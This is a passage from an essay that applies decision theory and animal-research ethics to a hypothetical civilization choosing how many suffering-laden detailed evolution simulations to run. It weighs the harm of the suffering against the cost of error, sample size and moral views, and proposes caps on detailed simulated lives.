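The risk of error the civilization should accept depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. The earlier designs were meant to achieve a standard error of 1 point with the least suffering, but the choice of 1 point was arbitrary. A civilization that is merely curious could accept a much larger error, while one that will act on the answer across many planets might want a smaller one.

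### Putting a price on error

Let s be the harm done by one detailed run, and K the harm done by an error of 1 point in the final answer. Suppose harm grows with the square of the error, so that being 2 points off is four times as bad. If coarse runs are harmless and unlimited, the average squared error is (1 − ρ²)σ²/n, and the expected total is

total loss = s × n + K × (1 − ρ²)σ²/n

Another detailed run adds s to the first term and takes about K(1 − ρ²)σ²/n² off the second. The total is lowest when these two amounts are equal, which gives

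best n = σ × √(K(1 − ρ²)/s)

In the running example, with s = 1 and K = 10, the best n is 10 × √0.975, or about 10. The runs then cause about 10 units of harm, and the remaining error adds about 10 more, for a total of 19.75.

*A Broad and General Sequential Sampling Scheme* (2022) traces this kind of model, for ordinary samples without coarse partners, to a 1959 paper by Robbins. It adds that no sample size fixed in advance can minimize the loss, because σ is unknown. This is another reason to decide after each detailed history whether to run the next.

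To see what K = 10 might mean, let one unit be the suffering in one detailed history. Suppose the civilization will use the answer to manage wildlife on a million planets, each with as much future suffering as one history contains. If an error of 1 point led to decisions that increased this suffering by 0.001%, the extra harm would be 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10 units.

The table gives the best plan for other values of K. Its last column compares that plan with making no detailed runs and trusting the coarse average. If the coarse program has a bias of b points, the penalty for trusting it is K × b². With K = 10, this is less than 19.75 only if the bias is below about 1.4 points.

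| Harm from a 1-point error (K) | Best number of detailed runs | Standard error | No detailed runs is better if the coarse bias is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 31 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 312 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The first two rows assume that the civilization sets λ in advance, since it can't fit a reliable slope to one pair or three.

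Nobody could estimate K precisely, but moderate mistakes do little damage. If the civilization overestimates K fourfold, it makes twice as many detailed runs as it should, and its expected loss rises by only 25%. A hundredfold mistake makes the loss five times as large. The best number of detailed runs also depends on the assumption that harm grows with the square of the error. If harm were proportional to the error, at 10 units per point, the best number would be about 5 instead of 10.

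*Current sample size conventions* (Bacchetti 2010) describes a rule that doesn't require K, meant for new topics about which very little is known. The rule is to choose the sample size that minimizes the total cost divided by the square root of the sample size. Here, the cost is suffering. If building and debugging the detailed program will take test runs with as much suffering as eight histories, the rule is to run eight more histories after the tests. This makes sense only as a plan for the whole project, because suffering that the test runs have already caused is no reason to cause more.

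### Who pays for a wrong answer

Unlike most patients in medical trials, the simulated animals suffer for the study and gain nothing from it. In *Ethics and Sample Size*, Bacchetti, Wolf and colleagues (2005) hold that researchers can ask people to accept a net burden if the study's expected value to society is greater, the risks are kept low, and the participants make an informed decision to take part. A simulated animal can't make that decision. If an intelligent species evolves in the simulation, its members could in principle agree to continue, but only after hundreds of millions of years of animal life.

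A wrong answer harms others, and how much depends on why the civilization wants to know how cooperative evolved species are. If it is deciding whether to contact one, an error could lead to a war that kills people on both sides. If it is only settling an argument between two historians, an error hurts almost nobody. In that case a K of 0.001 would overstate the harm, and even at that value, a coarse program that is 10 points off would do a tenth of a unit of harm, far less than running a single detailed history.

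An error is also harmless if it leaves the decision unchanged. Suppose the civilization will make contact if the true average score is above 45. The coarse average is 52, and the civilization's estimate of the coarse program's bias is centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The chance that the true average is below 45 is then about 1 in 4,000, so more detailed runs are very unlikely to change the plan. If the threshold were 51, the chance that the true average is below it would be 31%, and detailed runs might be worthwhile, provided that contact at a score of 50 would be much worse than contact at 52. Bacchetti recommends choosing sample sizes by estimating the value of the information at each size and subtracting the cost.

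The civilization may be able to reduce K. If it first exchanges messages and waits to see what happens, a wrong estimate of cooperation will do less damage than if it sends a fleet. Reducing K from 10 to 1 lowers the best number of detailed runs from 10 to 3.

### Judging the bias without detailed runs

To use the threshold of 1.4 points to avoid detailed runs entirely, the civilization would need to know the coarse program's bias, and the most direct way to measure that bias is with detailed runs. The philosopher and computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg has pointed out a similar problem with plans to replace laboratory animals with virtual ones. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he said in a talk that virtual animals are no use for testing until they are accurate, and that making them accurate will probably require tests on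 real ones.

The civilization doesn't have to know the bias exactly, though. It needs a reasonable judgement of how large the bias could be, which it can base on theory, on records of real animals and on cheaper simulations. Suppose it corrects for any bias it expects, and its remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2 points. In the running example, a single detailed run leaves a variance of 9.75, so this judgement is worth as much as 9.75/2² ≈ 2.4 detailed runs. If the civilization combines it with the new results, the best number of runs becomes

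best n = σ × √(K(1 − ρ²)/s) − α

where α is the number of runs that its existing knowledge is worth. With K = 10, this is 9.9 − 2.4, or between 7 and 8. *A Closed-Form EVSI Expression for a Multinomial Data-Generating Process* (2023) derives a rule of the same form for outcomes that fall into categories.

Once the existing knowledge is as informative as 10 detailed runs, which happens when the uncertainty about the bias is about 1 point, the best number of new runs is zero. So for K = 10 the civilization can skip the detailed runs if it has good reason to think the coarse program is within a point or two of the truth. Showing this for a survival table would take a lot of evidence. In Dabi and Schrider's tests, even rescaling, which leaves the organisms and rules unchanged, produced errors ranging from under 1% to 141%.

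Overconfidence is the more harmful mistake here. Trusting a coarse program that is 5 points off does 10 × 5² = 250 units of harm, while making ten detailed runs to check a program that was already perfect does about 20. A civilization that doubts its own judgement should therefore probably make a few detailed runs, and it could begin with short episodes.

### When the sample is too small to help

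People who study animal experiments have argued for years about whether small samples waste lives. *A Novel Approach to the Design and Sample Size Planning* (2026) reports that laboratories in the European Union used more than 9 million animals in 2022, and that researchers usually keep groups small, partly to meet ethical requirements.

As a result, most experiments have little chance of detecting the effects they test for. Bonapersona, Hoijtink and Sarabdjitsingh (2021), in *Increasing the statistical power of animal experiments with historical control data*, examined 1,935 experiments in neuroscience and metabolism. Their median power, or chance of detecting a real effect, was 18%. Only 12.5% of studies had the usual 80% power, even for effects that are large by the field's standards. A typical experiment had ten animals per group, which gives 18% power for a medium effect of half a standard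 deviation. Reaching about 80% takes 65 per group.

*Reduce or not reduce* (2026) says that animals in experiments that are too small "would have died for nothing". *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?* (2010) adds that such an experiment may lead people to conclude that a useful treatment doesn't work. *Between two stools* attributes part of the problem to too much emphasis on reducing the number of animals. *A power solution for animal experiments*, a news article from Bonapersona's university hospital, UMC Utrecht, describes the paradox that being more ethical takes more animals.

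Bacchetti and colleagues reject this argument, at least for human volunteers. A study ten times as large imposes ten times the burden but produces less than ten times the value, whether value means power or the width of the confidence interval. Small studies therefore have the highest value per participant. In their example, which assumes a small effect and a fairly heavy burden, studies are worth the burden up to about 130 people per group, where the power is only 53%. A study large enough for 80% power would not be worth it. They conclude that an ethics committee has more reason to ask whether a study is too large than whether it is too small.

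CTSpedia's *"Wasted" Animals*, a note on a reference site for medical researchers, applies the same reasoning to animals. It accepts the critics' assumption that an experiment without a significant result wastes all its animals, and shows that larger samples still increase the expected number wasted. Bonapersona's figures illustrate this. An experiment with 20 animals and 18% power wastes an average of 0.82 × 20 ≈ 16 animals. One with 130 animals and 81% power wastes 0.19 × 130 ≈ 25, not counting any animals it used beyond the number it needed. Small experiments also use fewer animals per real effect detected, about 111 compared with 160.

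But the small experiments produce less trustworthy results. If half the effects that researchers test are real, and 5% of tests on the other half give false alarms, then 22% of significant results are false at 18% power, compared with only 6% at 81% power. False results can lead to further experiments on animals and to trials of treatments that don't work. Bacchetti and colleagues acknowledge that small studies may also go unpublished and that readers may take an unclear result as proof of no effect, but they reply that researchers can prevent both problems without using more participants. CTSpedia also describes a stricter standard from the other side of the debate, under which a small trial is ethical only if the researchers have a clear plan for combining its results with those of later trials.

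In the civilization's case, both sides can be right, depending on how it uses the results. Suppose K is 10 and the coarse program's bias is 2 points, so that trusting the coarse average gives an expected loss of 40 units. If the civilization makes one detailed run and applies the full correction, the expected loss rises to 1 + 97.5 = 98.5. The animals in that run would suffer, and the estimate would be expected to get worse, because luck in a single run adds more error than the correction removes. With the full correction, any number of detailed runs from 3 to 37 is better than none, and 10 is best.

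Suppose instead that the civilization starts by expecting a bias of about 2 points in either direction and applies only part of the observed correction. With one run, it should apply 29% of the correction, and its expected loss is then about 29 units. Even one run is now better than none, and each further run helps less than the last, as Bacchetti and colleagues would expect. So a very small sample can be worth running, but its benefit can be lost if the civilization trusts it as much as a large one.

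Bonapersona and colleagues propose getting more from small experiments by reusing control animals from earlier studies. Each old animal counts as a fraction of a new one, depending on how similar the studies are. In a test on mice, published data worth about 51 animals made up for removing 83 of the 132 controls. In simulated new experiments with the same total numbers of animals as the published ones, the share with enough power to detect large effects rose from 12.5% to 69%, even though each old animal counted for only 0.3 of a new one. If the civilization has 20 detailed histories from earlier questions and gives each a weight of 0.3, they are worth six new ones, so it needs about four more instead of ten. The weight is a matter of judgement, and setting it too high would carry over errors from histories that aren't comparable.

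### The Three Rs

Under the Three Rs, the usual ethical framework for animal experiments, researchers should replace animals with other methods where they can, reduce the number they use, and refine procedures so that each animal suffers less. *Ensuring transparency and minimization of methodologic bias in preclinical pain research* interprets reduction as using the smallest number of animals that can answer the research question, so an experiment with too few animals violates it as much as one with too many.

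The civilization's design combines replacement and reduction. Coarse runs replace most detailed histories, and the correction estimator reduces the number of those that remain. Refinement would mean changing the detailed histories so that the animals in them suffer less.

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. An emulation is a program that copies the workings of a particular kind of brain. Sandberg says in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that people probably won't agree on whether software can suffer, so researchers should assume that an emulated animal may be as conscious as the original. They could give it virtual painkillers or leave out the systems that produce pain.

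Switching off pain works better for a virtual laboratory mouse than for a simulation of evolution. Someone who studies how a drug affects a mouse's liver can probably switch off the mouse's pain without changing the result. But in evolution, pain affects which animals reproduce, so removing it would bias the results, just as leaving out painful lives would. The civilization could still remove pain where it no longer affects the results, for example in a dying insect that has laid its last eggs and doesn't care for its young, as long as its behaviour affects no other animal.

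#### Fewer animals that suffer more

Reduction and refinement can also conflict. A laboratory can use one animal in three experiments, or three animals in one experiment each. The civilization faces a similar choice because the most informative lives may be the hardest. If the table's errors vary most during droughts, the civilization will learn more from an animal that lives through a drought than from one that doesn't.

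Suppose that 300 lives in a drought are as informative as 1,000 ordinary ones, but each drought life contains three times as much suffering. If an ordinary life contains one unit of suffering, the drought plan has 900 units in total and the ordinary plan has 1,000. Someone who cares only about the total would choose the drought plan, but someone who thinks that a life with three times the suffering is more than three times as bad might not. If badness grew with the square of the suffering in a life, the total badness would be 300 × 9 = 2,700 for the drought plan and 1,000 for the ordinary plan.

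The answer also depends on what the suffering consists of. Three mild injuries in one life may be no worse than one mild injury in each of three lives. But if the third injury is agonizing because of the first two, counting injuries understates the harm. The civilization should compare the two plans by the intensity and duration of the suffering, as well as the number of lives.

### How different moral views judge the trade

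The decision model adds up harms and treats a unit of suffering in a simulation as equal to a unit caused by a wrong answer. This fits the view that only total suffering matters. On that view, running ten detailed histories is right if it prevents more suffering than the histories contain, no matter who suffers.

If pleasure also counts and the average simulated life is good on balance, then s is negative and each detailed history is a benefit in itself. Replacing one with a survival table would then be a loss, and the model implies that the civilization should run as many detailed histories as it can. Nobody knows whether such lives are good on balance, so even the sign of s is uncertain when pleasure is counted.

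The Asymmetry, which DiGiovanni describes, avoids that conclusion. It holds that creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, but creating one with more happiness than suffering is at best neutral. On this view, the happy lives in a history don't make up for the miserable ones, so s stays positive as long as some lives are miserable.

DiGiovanni also describes views that give some forms of suffering absolute priority, so that an act that doesn't increase such suffering overall is always better than one that does. Suppose being eaten alive is suffering of that kind. If the civilization would lose only money or knowledge from a wrong answer, no amount of either could justify a single detailed history in which an animal is eaten alive. But if a wrong answer would lead to many more animals being eaten alive on real planets, the same view could require detailed runs. The decision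 model still applies, with s and K counting only the suffering that has priority.

Even a small chance of extreme suffering matters on such a view. If a coarse program has a one-in-a-million chance of being sentient, its expected extreme suffering is small but above zero, and no benefit except preventing extreme suffering could outweigh it. A strict version of the view might therefore forbid coarse runs too, unless they prevented extreme suffering elsewhere.

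On other views, it is wrong to use sentient beings merely as instruments, whatever the numbers. Ten detailed histories are then less bad than a hundred but still wrong, and a large K does not justify them. Breeding a real animal for a painful experiment is also wrong on these views, even though the animal would not otherwise have existed, so the same point about simulated animals doesn't settle the matter. A prohibition must specify how likely sentience has to be before it applies. A 50% chance is probably enough, but a rule that applied at any probability above zero would forbid survival tables and a great deal of ordinary software.

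The philosopher Thomas Metzinger reaches a similar prohibition for a different reason. According to Gizmodo, he argued in 2003 that creating software that can suffer would be deeply unethical. The first conscious machines would probably have serious defects and experience them, much like infants deliberately engineered with mental impairments for research. They would also have no one to represent them on an ethics committee. The argument applies most clearly to the civilization's test runs, where a programming error in an early version of the detailed program might leave animals in pain that never stops. Sampling fewer finished histories would not reduce that suffering.

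Someone unsure which of these views is right could look for options that most of them support. DiGiovanni notes that some approaches to moral uncertainty recommend an act that is good on many plausible views over the best act on the most likely one. Replacing 100 detailed histories with 10 and a large number of coarse ones is better according to all the views above, except the one that simulated lives are good on balance. Someone with a strict view of extreme suffering might object to the coarse runs, but would still prefer this plan if those runs contained less expected suffering than the 90 histories they replaced. Making even ten detailed runs is much more controversial. Calibrating the coarse program on real records raises none of these objections, so the civilization should probably do as much of that as it can first.

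### Cheaper answers and more questions

If each answer causes less suffering, the civilization may ask for more of them. Tomasik similarly thinks that most people who suddenly gained a great deal of computing power would use it to run many more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) suggests that minds living in simulated worlds for research, art or entertainment could become the largest group of digital minds, because so many uses are possible. It calls this highly speculative, since such minds serve no obvious need and might be controversial.

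The decision model shows how large a rebound sensible planning alone would produce. Suppose a civilization with no coarse program made 100 detailed runs because K was 100. Adding a coarse program with a correlation of 0.95 would let it match its old precision with 10 detailed runs, but the best number would be 31 because greater precision would now be worth having. Suffering would therefore fall by 69% instead of 90%.

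Coarse runs make more questions worth asking, which could cancel out the reduction in suffering. Without coarse runs, answering a question with K = 10 takes 32 detailed histories, and the total loss from suffering and error is 63 units. With them, it takes 10 histories and the total loss is 20 units, so questions whose answers are worth between 20 and 63 units become worth asking. If the civilization asks more than 3.2 times as many questions as before, its simulations will contain more suffering. This may still be justified if the answers prevent enough suffering elsewhere, but not by counting suffering saved on questions the civilization would not otherwise have asked.

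Saad also warns that people who build simulations for research tend to underestimate their potential for harmful uses. Once a detailed program exists, someone else can run it a million times for entertainment, and carefully limiting the first ten histories would not prevent that.

#### A cap on detailed lives

One remedy is to limit the total number of detailed lives across all questions. Better methods would then improve the answers without adding suffering. The civilization would also have to divide the runs between questions, and if the questions have the same σ and ρ, it should do so in proportion to the square root of K. For example, if three questions have K values of 1, 10 and 100, the best division of 30 histories is 2, 7 and 21. Without a cap, the questions would get 3, 10 and 31.

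People could easily evade a cap on histories by making each history longer or filling it with more animals. A cap on lives is better, but people could still choose harsher lives. Capping total expected suffering would avoid both problems, and the cap could include coarse runs by counting each as w detailed runs. But the civilization would have to agree on how likely each kind of program is to be sentient, and people who want to run more simulations would have a reason to argue for low probabilities.

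Another drawback of a cap is that an urgent question may arise after the civilization has used it up. The civilization could hold some runs in reserve, or allow exceptions when K is very large. But researchers have an incentive to exaggerate K, so someone else should make that decision.

Other civilizations, or groups within the same one, may not accept any limit. Saad gives about a 5% chance that humans will universally enforce a ban on large simulations with conscious minds, if these become feasible. Tomasik thinks that people who want to reduce suffering should generally bargain with the supporters of powerful technologies instead of trying to stop them, because they are so unlikely to win completely. Tomasik's example is space colonization, but the same reasoning could apply here. Researchers who would refuse to stop simulating evolution might agree to run most of it coarsely under a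 cap, since they would still get most of their answers.

### Leaving the question unanswered

The civilization could also decide not to simulate and rely on what it already believes, which might come from its own evolutionary history and a few general arguments. If that guess is typically 10 points off and K is 10, the expected harm is 1,000 units, compared with about 20 for ten detailed runs. Under the decision model, refusing to simulate would then be a serious mistake, though someone who forbids using sentient beings as instruments would still refuse.

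For questions of pure curiosity, however, K is 0.001, so a guess that is 10 points off does 0.1 units of harm, and one detailed history does ten times as much. The civilization could still run coarse histories if it is confident that they are harmless. It would learn something even without knowing how large the bias is, but it should report the answer as unchecked.

Many questions fall between these extremes, and for some it is best to wait. Suppose a century of work on theory and real animals would reduce the uncertainty about the coarse program's bias from 3 points to 1. With K = 10, the best number of detailed runs would then fall from about 9 to 0. Waiting does little harm if the civilization doesn't need the answer yet, but if a rival's fleet is due in 50 years, the civilization would have to guess how to meet it.
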